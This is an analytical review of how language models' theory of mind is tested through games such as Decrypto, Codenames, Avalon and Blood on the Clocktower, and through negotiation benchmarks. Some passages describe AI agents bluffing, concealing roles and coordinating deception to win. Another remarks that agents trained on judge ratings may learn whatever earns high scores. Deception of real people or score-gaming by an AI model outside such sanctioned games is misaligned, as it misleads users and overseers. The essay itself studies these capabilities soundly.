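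- Prompt C also reveals the keywords, but asks what a second interceptor would have thought they were before the reveal.

The analysis included only turns on which Eve answered A incorrectly. Comparing B with A measures representational change, which is recognising that one's own belief used to be different. Comparing C with A measures whether Eve can attribute a false belief to someone else.

Suppose the keywords are again condition, task, issue and device, and Eve answers prompt A with "health, work, trouble, gadget". Under weak scoring, she passes B or C with any answer that differs from the real keywords, while under strong scoring she has to repeat her answer to A.

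Most models did well under weak scoring. Llama 3.1-70B, a 2024 model, scored slightly higher than newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and o1 at its high reasoning setting. Under strong scoring, every model scored 10% or less.

The strong scores are low partly for a reason that has little to do with theory of mind. A child in the Smarties task has just seen the box and can remember saying "Smarties". Lupu and colleagues gave the model playing Eve each prompt independently, so when it gets prompt B it has no record of any answer to prompt A. It has to reproduce the four words it would have given to prompt A, chosen from an almost unlimited vocabulary. If a model came up with the same word 56% of the time for each keyword, independently, it would match all four only about 10% of the time.

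For prompt C, the strong criterion also assumes that a second interceptor would make exactly the same guesses as the first. "Illness, work, trouble, gadget" would be a reasonable answer about someone else, but it fails. The weak criterion is too lenient, since four random words pass. Lupu and colleagues say success on the strong version likely requires a self-consistent representation of the keywords or strong counterfactual reasoning, and a low score can't show which of these is missing. Giving the model prompt A twice, worded differently, would help by showing how often its answers match when there is no reveal and no other player.

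### What does Alice think Eve will guess?

The second experiment tests perspective taking, the ability to reason from the position of someone who has different information. After Alice gives her hints, Lupu and colleagues ask her to predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, but Eve did so on about 52% of turns.

That comparison is less decisive than it seems, because Alice has to name a single guess. If rain is slightly more likely than not every day, a forecaster who can only say "rain" or "dry" should say "rain" every day. Likewise, once Eve has several hints for each number, the real code may often be her most likely guess, even on turns when her chance of finding it is only slightly above half. Alice could therefore sensibly predict an interception on nearly every such turn. Asking her for the probability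 of an interception would be a better test.

In the first turn of the game that Lupu and colleagues print, the keywords are hill, library, material and marriage, the code is 1-4-3, and Claude 3.7's hints are "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". Eve, the interceptor, does not know the keywords, so she has one chance in 24 of guessing the code. But when Claude 3.7 listed what she knows, it began with the four keywords, and it then predicted that she would guess 1-4-3. o1 made the same mistake. When Lupu and colleagues changed the prompt to state that the interceptor does not know the keywords, o1 acknowledged this but still reasoned that she might think of a hill, a marriage and a material, and would translate these into 1-4-3 "in some consistent numbering system".

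Claude 3.7 and o1 attributed their own knowledge to Eve. This is the merging error that FANToM tests for, except that here the model is playing a game and makes the error about its opponent. Llama 3.1-70B noted that without the keywords Eve's guess would probably be random, and predicted 2-3-4. Over the whole experiment, though, Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models'. A model that always expects an interception will be right about half the time in this game, so the mistake the experiment was meant to expose can raise a model's prediction accuracy.

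Lupu and colleagues call the result a double failure because Alice should have given different hints if she expected an interception. They suspect that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has taught reasoning models to always give a definite answer, but they haven't tested this.

Lupu and colleagues' prompts may also have encouraged obvious hints. The instructions for Alice include an example in which she hints at "hat" with "cap" after an earlier "top", and at "fire" with "flame" after an earlier "heat". The example never mentions Eve. In one game printed in the paper, Llama 3.1-8B copied the example almost word for word, hinting at "house" with "shelter" after "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence". Lupu and colleagues tested 625 combinations of prompts with the two Llama models and found that game length depended much more on the model than on the wording.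 This partly addresses the concern about the prompts for the Llama models, but not for the reasoning models.

### Models in place of the human players

Eve won the great majority of games between language models. To compare the models with people, Lupu and colleagues had pairs of people play ten games as Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then replayed the games three times with each model in Bob's place, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses. A game ends after Bob guesses wrong twice, so he can make at most 20 wrong guesses over ten games.

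| Decoder (Bob) | Wrong guesses in ten games | Games won | Average turns survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 12.7 | 16.7% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3.3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 6.7% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 3.3% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 0% | 3.0 |
| ExploreToM-8B | 20 | 0% | 2.5 |
| GloVe | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 0% | 2.7 |

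Lupu and colleagues conclude that all the models play worse than people and that only Claude 3.7 comes close. People won four of ten games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 74% for their win rate. Claude 3.7 won five of 30 replays of the same ten games, so these data can't establish that people win more often than it does. The evidence that people play better is stronger for the other models, which made many more wrong guesses.

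The replay also put the models at a disadvantage. A human Alice could see what her partner had misunderstood and adjust her next hint, but when a model took Bob's place, its mistakes had no effect on what Alice said next. In that respect, the replay is closer to a transcript test with an assigned role than to live interaction.

GloVe and Word2Vec are simple programs that represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. As Alice, each program picks a hint from the 16 words closest to the keyword. As Bob, it assigns each hint to the closest keyword. Teams of these programs beat teams of language models, which is the basis for the claim that language models lag behind "simple word-embedding baselines". But Alice and Bob share a method set beforehand, and if they use the same word lists, Bob never guesses wrong. HatBot succeeds in Hanabi in the same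 way. When GloVe was paired with Word2Vec and hints were chosen from a much larger set of words, most games ended in miscommunication. With human hints, both programs lost every game.

The results are different when a model replaces Eve and tries to intercept the human teams' codes. Against Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, the human teams would have won only 20% of their games. (Lupu and colleagues' text gives the novices' win rate against the strongest interceptors as 33%, which doesn't match their table.) GloVe also held the teams to 20%, although it intercepted only nine codes, compared with 14 for Claude 3.7 and 15 for DeepSeek-R1. As Eve, GloVe only compares each new hint with the average of the old ones. A player can evidently intercept codes quite well without thinking about Alice, so success as Eve is poor evidence of theory of mind.

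Van Duijn and colleagues summarise the benchmark as showing that reasoning models do even worse than older models. That is true of the questions put to Alice and Eve, but not of play with human hints, where Claude 3.7 won the most games as Bob and DeepSeek-R1 came second. The two findings are compatible because Claude 3.7 made its perspective-taking mistake as Alice, who has to imagine a listener without the keywords, while Bob can usually succeed by matching hints to keywords he can see.

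### Training on stories

ExploreToM is a program that searches for stories that are hard for models. The Decoder reported in *Language models still can't pass complex theory of mind tests, Meta shows* that GPT-4o got only 9% of the answers right on the harder tests. Melanie Sclar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on theory of mind data from ExploreToM to make ExploreToM-8B. If practice on stories built a general ability to track what others know, ExploreToM-8B should play Decrypto better than Llama 3.1-8B.

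ExploreToM-8B did not outperform Llama 3.1-8B in either role. As Eve, ExploreToM-8B intercepted 4.0 codes in the ten human games (standard error 2.3), while Llama 3.1-8B intercepted 6.3 (standard error 0.9). As Bob, both models lost every game through wrong guesses. ExploreToM-8B lasted 2.53 turns on average (standard error 0.09) and Llama 3.1-8B lasted 3.00 (standard error 0.15).

Lupu and colleagues describe the trained model as worse in both roles, which slightly overstates the results. The difference in interceptions is smaller than its margin of error, and human teams won slightly fewer games against ExploreToM-8B (43%) than against the original (47%). The difference in turns survived is larger relative to its error, but the errors are based on only three runs of the same ten games, so they don't include how much the result would vary with different games.

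The safer conclusion is that training on stories gave one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, no measurable benefit. The model may have been too weak for any benefit to appear. It makes basic mistakes in this game, and Lupu and colleagues found that it couldn't understand the perspective-taking prompt at all. A model that already plays reasonably well would be a better test.

### Have newer models caught up?

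*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* appeared at ICML in 2026 with a revised abstract. Lupu and colleagues now limit the comparison with people and word embeddings to "key game metrics". They also claim that the benchmark is the first platform to isolate theory of mind in an interactive setting, whereas they had earlier claimed it was the first for designing interactive experiments. They still report that state-of-the-art reasoning models do significantly worse on the in-game experiments than older models. The abstract names no models, so it doesn't show whether that finding holds for models newer than those of 2024 and early 2025.

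They also now compare the models' gaps with those of children under five. The comparison fits perspective taking, where a young child may assume that everyone sees what the child sees. It fits the Smarties results less well. Young children who fail that task usually name what is really in the box. Weak scoring detects this mistake, and most of the models avoided it.

The game is still hard for small models. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 samples in each role, with copies of the same model as the other players. It won 10.4% as decoder and 87.4% as interceptor. Prompting it to think about the other players' knowledge and goals raised its decoder score only to 12.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training it to write out a summary of its partner's reasoning gave 13.6%. The paper's own method, which trains the model to predict a compressed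 numerical version of that reasoning, gave 14.8%, a gain that is hard to explain by chance.

The closest evidence for newer and larger models comes from a simpler task. In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) gave a model a list of up to 12 words and told it which one was the secret. The model had to write a short message showing an ally who knows the secret that the model knows it too, without giving the word away to a listener who doesn't. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" works well because an informed ally will think of a magician, while an outsider may not.

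Other language models played the two listeners. The ally had to pick the real message out of six, and the outsider had to pick the secret from the list. Avsian and Heck converted the two success rates into a utility and a leakage, each running from 0 at chance to 1 at certainty, and scored each message by

$$\text{Utility} \times (1 - \text{Leakage})$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, people averaged 59.2, compared with 21.0 for GPT-5.4 and 22.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's messages were nearly as useful to the ally as the human ones (88.4 against 91.3) but leaked about twice as much (69.2 against 33.8). Giving a synonym for the category scored 28.4, higher than either model. The best model score was 40.8, from the much smaller Gemma-3-27B, which wrote one message and then based a second, more indirect message on it. This suggests the models can do better than their first attempts.

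The scores depend on how the simulated listeners, which were older models, understand the messages. These listeners agreed with the most common human answer on 88.9% of the ally's decisions but only 66.7% of the outsider's. SNEAK also has only one message, so nobody replies and no record of hints builds up. Still, the models released by early 2026 gave away too much to the uninformed listener, which is also how Alice tends to lose in Decrypto.

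*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) describes a related pattern in a game where two players have to coordinate their choice of words. When the players had different information, most failures came from models that kept track of their own knowledge but misjudged or ignored the other player's. In many other cases, a model tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate.

These results may not hold for every interactive task. Prolific, which recruits research participants, tested six models on a task where an agent must act on what others believe without holding a conversation. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to outperform the human participants, though it was less consistent than they were across contexts.

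### Codenames

Codenames also requires hints that fit what the listener knows, but no eavesdropper tries to work out a secret from them. Two teams share a board of 25 words. On each team, a codemaster knows which words belong to which side, and a guesser doesn't. The codemaster gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "metal 3", and the guesser picks words from the board. Picking a word that isn't the team's own ends the turn, and picking the one "assassin" word loses the game.

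Suppose that in Codenames, "pool" and "beach" belong to your team and "sink" is the assassin. "Water 2" fits both of your words, but it also fits "sink", and your guesser doesn't know that "sink" is the assassin. You have to ignore what you know about the board and ask which words your partner will think of first. "Swimsuit 2" is much safer. The other team also hears the clue, but this matters little because it points to words they don't want.

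Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with various teammates. Programs based on word embeddings did better than language models when paired with a copy of themselves, but the language models' performance dropped much less when their teammate was a different model or program. Some models played cautiously and others took risks. In preliminary tests, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly better than the rest. The framework let players retry an invalid answer up to ten times, whereas in the competition that *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes, a team loses its turn after an invalid guess.

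Language models may play well with unfamiliar partners in Codenames simply because they associate words in similar ways. But even copies of the same model can interpret a hint differently. In a Decrypto game between copies of Llama 3.1-8B, Alice used "biology" as a hint for "cell" and Bob took it to mean "mother". Stephenson and colleagues describe the more demanding skill of adapting clues to what a teammate knows, such as choosing a clue about medieval history for someone who knows the subject, or a simpler clue for a beginner. Researchers could test for this skill by giving a codemaster the same board with each of two teammates who know different things, and checking whether the clue changes.

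## Avalon: inferring hidden roles and concealing what one knows

In Avalon, a board game Don Eskridge published in 2012, each player gets a secret role on the good or the evil side. Unlike in Decrypto and Codenames, most players don't know who is on their side. The good players' main task is to work this out from what everyone says and does.

A game has up to five quests, and all discussion is public. For each quest, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes on it openly. If the team is rejected, the next player becomes leader and proposes another. Each member of an approved team secretly plays a card to pass or sabotage the quest, and one sabotage card is usually enough to make it fail. The group learns how many sabotage cards were played, but not who played them. Evil wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, an evil player, the Assassin, guesses who Merlin is, and evil still wins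 if the guess is right.

With five players, three are good and two are evil:

| Role | Side | Knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal servant (two players) | Good | Only their own role |
| Merlin | Good | Who is good and who is evil |
| Minion | Evil | Who is good and who is evil, but not which good player is Merlin |
| Assassin | Evil | The same as the Minion |

### What a servant can infer from one card

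Suppose Ines is a loyal servant and the other players are A, B, C and D. Two of these four are evil, so there are six possible pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Each of the four belongs to three of the six pairs, so at the start each is evil with probability 1/2.

A and B go on the first quest, and one sabotage card appears. Good players have no reason to sabotage, so Ines can rule out CD as the evil pair. Her other conclusions depend on how she thinks evil players behave. If they sabotage at every opportunity, A and B can't both be evil, because there would have been two cards. The remaining pairs are AC, AD, BC and BD. A is in two of the four, so the probability that A is evil is still 1/2.

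Now suppose each evil player sabotages half the time, independently. If A and B are both evil, they will produce exactly one card with probability $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. The pairs AC, AD, BC and BD also produce one card with probability 1/2. Five pairs are therefore equally likely, and A belongs to three of them, so A is evil with probability 3/5. In general, if each evil player sabotages with probability $s$,

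$$P(\text{A is evil} \mid \text{one card}) = \frac{2s(1-s) + 2s}{2s(1-s) + 4s} = \frac{2-s}{3-s}$$

If evil players always sabotage, Ines can infer from the failed quest that exactly one of A and B is evil, and exactly one of C and D. She therefore has no more reason to suspect A, who went on the quest, than C, who stayed behind.

Her assumption matters even more when the quest succeeds. The table also includes a third way of reasoning, in which Ines only rules out impossible pairs and treats the rest as equally likely.

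| Ines's assumption | One card: A evil | One card: C evil | No card: A evil | No card: C evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil players always sabotage | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Each sabotages half the time | 60% | 40% | 38% | 62% |
| Only cross out the impossible | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

A servant who assumes that evil players always sabotage is easy to fool. If A is evil and knows that Ines assumes this, A can let the first quest succeed and gain her trust for the rest of the game. A's choice depends on a second-order belief about what Ines believes.

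Different players also sabotage at different rates. *InMind* (2025) argues that even a model with plausible output may be of little use as a collaborator if it can't capture how an individual player reasons and adapt to it.

### Merlin's problem

If Merlin told the servants who is evil and they believed it, they could keep both evil players off the teams and win three quests, but the Assassin would then know whom to name as Merlin.

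In Decrypto, Alice can use the keywords, which Bob knows and Eve doesn't. Merlin shares no such private information with the servants. The servants hear exactly what the Assassin hears, and the Assassin, unlike them, already knows who the evil players are. Merlin must hide having the same knowledge, so any hint must look like something a servant could have worked out.

*AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai et al., 2023) describes a Merlin who failed to conceal what he knew. Players 1, 2 and 3 had gone on a quest that failed with one sabotage card. Player 3 announced that players 1 and 2 were both evil, because both had voted for the team. Player 2, the Assassin, correctly named player 3 as Merlin, whose analysis had been too accurate for a servant. From the card alone, a servant in player 3's position could only have narrowed the evil players to five possible pairs, one of which was players 1 and 2.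 The votes made that pair more likely, but not certain.

The Assassin can reason about this with Bayes' rule, as Ines did about Omar's hint in Hanabi. There are three good players, so each is Merlin with probability 1/3 at first. Suppose a servant in player 3's position would name exactly the right pair with probability 1/5, and Merlin would do so with probability $m$. Once player 3 has named the right pair,

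$$P(\text{player 3 is Merlin}) = \frac{\tfrac13 m}{\tfrac13 m + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac15} = \frac{m}{m + 0.4}$$

A Merlin who always names the right pair has $m = 1$, and the probability rises to 71%. With $m = 1/5$, Merlin names the right pair no more often than a servant would, so the probability stays at 1/3, but Merlin also helps no more than a servant. To do better, Merlin has to estimate how much the Assassin thinks a servant could know at each point in the game and act on roughly that much knowledge.

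The servants can help by pretending to have hidden information, so that the Assassin mistakes one of them for Merlin. This too depends on what the Assassin believes the servants know.

The Assassin's failure to find Merlin is weak evidence of skilful concealment, because a Merlin who says nothing will often survive too. Researchers would also need to know whether Merlin's remarks made the servants' beliefs more accurate.

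### The first language-model players

Light and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 against rule-based bots. Their servant bot works as in the last row of the table above. It lists every possible combination of good and evil players, removes those the sabotage cards rule out, and ignores the votes and the discussion.

In a good role, GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of its games against evil bots, compared with 38.2% for good bots. In an evil role, it won 66.7%, compared with 61.8% for evil bots. Light and colleagues conclude that language models did not yet have the skills in deduction, persuasion, negotiation and deception needed to play Avalon well.

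These games are a poor test of persuasion and deception because a language model wrote the bots' lines in the discussion, but their decisions had no connection to what they or anyone else said. GPT-3.5 could not have talked a servant bot out of a suspicion, so its wins as an evil player don't show that it hid its role well. When it was a good player, looking for clues in the bots' remarks could only have distracted it. The 22.2% does show that it played worse than a short program that crosses out combinations.

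Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, used games between people, where the talk did matter. They asked models to identify the players' roles from long dialogues and found that the best models of the time did not match human performance. The models only read transcripts, so they did not have to hide anything or persuade anyone.

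Recursive contemplation (ReCon), a prompting method from 2023, has an agent reason about both first- and second-order beliefs during live play. The agent first considers, from its own perspective, what role each other player probably has, and drafts what it will say. It then considers how the others would interpret the draft and revises it before speaking. Merlin needs this second step to notice when a remark reveals too much knowledge.

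### Taking the beliefs out of the language model

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle similar to Ines's. Two of five players are evil, and each evil player sabotages 70% of the time. Alice and Bob's quest fails, and so does Carol and Dave's. The task is to work out how likely each player is to be evil.

Each team must have included one of the two evil players, so Eve is certainly good and each of the other four is evil with probability 1/2. The 70% makes no difference. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to deduce that Eve is good. The answer that Rahimirad and colleagues print gives all five players a 0.5 probability of being evil. The puzzle involves no dialogue or false beliefs, so the mistake is purely one of deduction.

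In the GRAIL agent, a language model handles the conversation and a separate program tracks who is probably evil. The program uses a factor graph, a network of variables linked by rules and probabilities. The variables are the players' roles and the record of teams, votes and results. One rule requires exactly two players to be evil.

GRAIL works in four steps:

1. A small neural network estimates from the public record how likely each player is to be evil. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 logged games, without the discussions.
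2. The language model reads the chat and judges whether the current suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same.
3. The program combines these judgements with the network's estimates and the rule about two evil players.
4. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if it considers every member more likely to be good than evil. The language model writes its messages to the group on the basis of the same beliefs.

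In step 2, the language model doesn't give a probability, because such models often handle numbers badly. Its judgement about player $j$ in round $t$ sets a starting probability of evil:

$$p(r_j^t) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \beta^t & \text{if higher} \\ 0.5 - \beta^t & \text{if lower} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the same} \end{cases}$$

The value of $\beta^t$ is close to zero in the early rounds, when there is little evidence, and increases later.

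The neural network in step 1 serves the same purpose as $s$ in Ines's calculation. It has learned from past games how good and evil players tend to behave, so GRAIL doesn't rely on the language model for this knowledge.

The method combines the evidence only approximately. For each player, it compares the most likely explanation in which that player is evil with the most likely one in which the player is good. When Ines has five equally likely pairs of evil players, a pair that includes A is as likely as a pair that doesn't. The method would therefore give A a 1/2 probability of being evil, although A belongs to three of the five pairs and the exact probability is 3/5. Rahimirad and colleagues chose the method because it handles fixed rules well, such as the number of evil players.

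The tests of GRAIL used a six-player game with four good players, two evil players, and no Merlin or Assassin. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1. The table gives the percentage of games that the good team won, and each cell is based on 20 games.

| Good team | Evil team: ReCon | Evil team: DeepSeek-R1 | Evil team: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45 | 70 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
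| ReCon | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| o4-mini | 5 | 25 | 50 |

GRAIL did exactly as well as the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, against two of these three opponents. It won only two more games than DeepSeek-R1 against the third, although Rahimirad and colleagues write that GRAIL consistently outperforms the others. GRAIL's clearer advantage is efficiency. It generated less than a tenth as much text as any of the other agents and still played well with much smaller language models.

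### GRAIL against people

In another experiment, two people played the evil side against a team of three agents and one person. The participants did not know that any of the players were AI agents. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games (67%), and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%). The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.054).

Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. The study had only 15 games, so the 95% confidence interval for GRAIL's win rate runs from about 38% to 88%. It also had no all-human good team for comparison, so the win rate doesn't show that people would have done worse in the agents' place.

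The votes are more informative. Rahimirad and colleagues treated each vote as a prediction of whether the proposed team included an evil player, and scored it with F1, which penalizes both missed evil players and false alarms. GRAIL scored significantly higher than both the human players and o4-mini. Participants also rated its suggestions more helpful than human players' suggestions, though Rahimirad and colleagues say it often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively.

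GRAIL had more trouble identifying evil players when they were people than when they were agents. In games between agents, its beliefs usually ended up close to certainty. With people, it could still tell the two sides apart but was less sure, and the language model's reading of the chat mattered more. Rahimirad and colleagues infer that people are better at deception than the agents were.

### Writing down what a suspect wants you to believe

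GRAIL tracks who is evil but not what each player thinks the others believe. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write down such beliefs. Its corpus has 5,000 utterances from 250 games, each with three good and two evil players. The games leave out Merlin and the Assassin, and one of the good players is an "Investigator" who has to identify the evil pair.

After each round, the Investigator writes a reasoning trace. For each of the other players, it explains their behavior first as if they were good, then as if they were evil. It rates its suspicion of the player on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "extreme" and states what the player believes. For strongly suspected players, it also states what they want the Investigator to believe, and why. The trace ends with a remark to the group and the names of the suspects.

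In one example from Saad and colleagues, a two-person quest has just failed, and a good player accuses an evil player, E1. E1 deflects, another good player says they are unsure, and the second evil player talks up their own fitness to lead. The Investigator strongly suspects E1 and infers that E1 expects the ambiguity to delay an accusation. The Investigator is therefore reasoning about what E1 expects the others to think, as well as about E1's role.

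Most of these games are synthetic. A program first fixed the roles and quest results, then chose teams and votes to match. Language models wrote the discussion, with each speaker assigned one of 37 tactics, such as cherry-picking or reverse accusation. GPT-5.4 then wrote two traces for each round without being told the roles. One of its two sets of instructions was a version of ReCon whose second step is to consider how each suspect is trying to influence the Investigator.

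The finished traces named both evil players by the end of 93.2% of games. Two annotators who didn't know the roles also closely agreed with each other and with the AI judge about which traces to keep. These checks support the accusations and the choice of traces, but they don't establish that the nested beliefs are true, because E1 is a character in generated text with no thoughts to check them against. The closest thing to a fact about E1's intentions is its assigned tactic, which the Investigator never sees, so comparing the traces with those tactics would be a more direct test.

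The voting rules in the generated games also accidentally reveal some players' roles. Only a player outside the proposed team can vote against it. Good players do so only if members of the team drew enough suspicion on earlier quests, and evil players do so only if everyone on the team is good. Nobody is under suspicion in the first round, so anyone who votes against the first team must be evil. In later rounds, anyone who votes against a team that goes on to fail must be good. To look honest, a real evil player might break this pattern by voting against a team that includes their partner.

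Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the corpus. On 25 unseen games, their best version outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. All four are much stronger models in general, but Qwen3-8B had trained on games generated by the same rules. It may have learned patterns in the votes or in the wording of the tactics without getting better at inferring what a deceiver was thinking.

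A further test on 20 games played by people is more convincing, since people don't follow the program's voting rule. Every trained version had a higher F1 score than the original Qwen3-8B in every round. This is good evidence that training on the corpus helps a small model find deceivers, but weaker evidence that the nested beliefs are responsible, because the training also teaches the model to examine the record and consider two explanations for each player's conduct.

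The Investigator in AVCORP also can't affect what happens in the game. Every proposed team is approved, the program sets the results before anyone speaks, and the Investigator's remark comes last in the round. This makes the test closer to FANToM than to a live game.

### Deduction, talk or beliefs?

An agent that trusts the wrong player in Avalon may have reasoned incorrectly, misread the conversation, or misjudged what another player believes. Rahimirad and colleagues provide the most evidence on which of these is the cause, because they tested GRAIL with parts removed.

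When GRAIL used Llama 3.1 8B to write its messages, it still won 75% of its games without the language model's reading of the chat. Without the factor graph, it did much worse with small language models than with large ones. This suggests that small models mainly struggle to combine the evidence correctly, which fits their failure to clear Eve.

However, the comparison puts the agent without the graph at a disadvantage. Its belief about a player can take only three values in any round, because it comes directly from the judgement of "higher", "lower" or "the same". Even an agent that read people very well would lose information that way. The graph also does more than deduction. Its neural network has learned from 100,000 games how people in each role behave, so part of its success comes from a model of other players stored outside the language model.

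Large models also have less trouble with deduction. The full DeepSeek-R1 can solve the puzzle about Eve, and its teams won almost as often as GRAIL's. Rahimirad and colleagues report that large models still struggle as games get longer and the social side becomes more important. For example, o4-mini and ReCon judged teams less accurately in the fifth round, when they had the most history to consider.

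When Rahimirad and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as an ordinary agent without the graph, the version with 405 billion parameters won less often than the one with 70 billion. The larger model's good players tended to comply when evil players made requests such as "I should be in the party". Evil players have a strong reason to ask for a place, so a good player should consider why the speaker wants one. The larger model may have believed that the speaker was good, or it may have suspected them and agreed anyway. The second case would be a failure of functional rather than literal theory of mind, and only a belief probe at that moment could distinguish the two.

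*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates some of these skills with two kinds of task in Avalon and the related game Werewolf. In social-reading tasks, the agent infers hidden roles from the dialogue and its private information. In social-influence tasks, it tries to change how the group votes. This distinguishes an agent that can't identify the evil players from one that identifies them but can't convince anyone. The social-reading score still combines deduction with an understanding of what people believe, and an agent may score well with little of that understanding. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) argues that when a game has only two sides, every cue points to a single hidden side, so a model with a good sense of language can do well without simulating its opponents' incentives.

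In Avalon without Merlin, someone who sounds evasive is probably evil, and a player can act on that without considering what anyone believes about anyone else. When Merlin is in the game, a perceptive remark gives the servants a reason to trust the speaker, but it also gives the Assassin a reason to name the speaker as Merlin.

### Why the evil side often wins more

In the tests by Light and colleagues, GPT-3.5 won three times as often in evil roles as in good ones. The bots showed a similar imbalance, winning 61.8% of the time as evil and 38.2% as good, so GPT-3.5's imbalance doesn't by itself show that language models deceive better than they detect deception. The bots' two rates add up to 100%, as they would if they came from the same games. GPT-3.5's win rate was 16 points lower than the bots' on the good side and about 5 points higher on the evil side.

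The rules account for much of this. Evil players start with the information that servants have to infer, and a single card can make a quest fail. Even after good completes three quests, evil can still win if the Assassin identifies Merlin. An Assassin who picks one of the three good players at random will be right a third of the time, so a good team that completed three quests in 57% of its games would win only 38% of them.

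Evil players also need less theory of mind to play passably. They know everyone's side, so they can do reasonable damage by joining a team and sabotaging it. But a servant who doesn't try to work out who is evil has almost no chance. In tests by Rahimirad and colleagues, good teams that played at random lost every game, even when the evil team also played at random.

Their results do offer weak evidence that thinking about one's audience helps with concealment. Against the four good teams in the table, ReCon won 75% of its games as the evil team, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36% for o4-mini. As the good team against those three evil teams, ReCon won 30% of its games and DeepSeek-R1 won 65%. Of the three, only ReCon has a built-in step that considers how others will take its words, which should be most useful to a player with something to hide.

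But the three agents also used different language models, and Rahimirad and colleagues warn that differences between the good and evil prompts make direct comparison hard. Running GPT-4.1 on the evil side with and without the revision step would show how much that step contributed.

Even then, an evil player only has to avoid looking evil. Merlin has to reveal enough to help the servants without letting the Assassin notice where the information came from. Both GRAIL and AVCORP leave out Merlin, and Rahimirad and colleagues say that playing the role would require second-order reasoning, which GRAIL doesn't have.

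More recent models seem able to coordinate a deception. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, another hidden-role game. He describes evil players improvising bluffs together to keep suspicion off their leader, and good players pooling their reasoning to expose them. He also saw limits in how well the models planned over a long game. But a bluff may succeed because the story would have convinced almost anyone. Stronger evidence of theory of mind would be a player changing its story because a particular listener knows something that contradicts it.

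## Negotiation and assistance: a partner's private preferences in live dialogue

Avalon's role cards specify who is evil, so a researcher can check a player's suspicions against them, but ordinary conversation has no such record. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early general setting for testing agents in conversation. In one of its 90 scenarios, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The seller's private goal is to get $90, and the buyer's is to pay $80. Two agents play the characters for up to 20 turns, and GPT-4 then rates each agent on seven scales, including how far it achieved its goal, whether it kept its secrets and whether it learned anything new. When models played the characters, GPT-4's ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings for goal completion (0.71) but only weakly for secret-keeping (0.22).

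A high goal score doesn't show what an agent knew about its partner. A buyer might get a chair for $80 by noticing that the seller was in a hurry, or by repeating "$80" until the seller gave in. The researcher knows the seller's goal because it was in the prompt, but a fluent transcript doesn't show that the buyer worked it out.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. On the 20 hardest tasks, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 out of 10 for goal completion with human partners, while people averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. When GPT-4 had a target price of $454, it sometimes opened with that bid and ended up paying more, whereas people started at $400. Opening at the target price is bad bargaining whatever the buyer believes about the seller, so this mistake doesn't show that GPT-4 misjudged the seller's preferences.

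Much of the later work kept this scoring. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train agents. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) put agents through many consecutive conversations and found that goal scores declined for models with a simple memory, but not for people. According to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), several groups had validated their training methods only on SOTOPIA and its hard subset. Training on such ratings teaches an agent whatever earns high scores, which may not include understanding its partner.

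### A deal that depends on reading the partner

Negotiation over several issues gives researchers something firmer to check. Suppose Omar is offering Ines a job, and they have to settle how many days she can work from home and when she starts. Ines wants more days at home and a late start, and Omar wants the opposite on both. Each has 100 points, privately divided between the two issues:

| | Days at home | Start date |
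|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70 | 30 |
| Omar | 30 | 70 |

If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If Ines gets all her days at home and Omar gets his start date, each gets 70. To see why, let $h$ be how far the first issue goes Ines's way, from 0 to 1, and $s$ how far the second does. Ines gets $70h + 30s$ and Omar gets $30(1-h) + 70(1-s)$, so together they get

$$100 + 40(h - s)$$

The total is highest, at 140, when $h = 1$ and $s = 0$. Meeting halfway looks fair but wastes 40 points.
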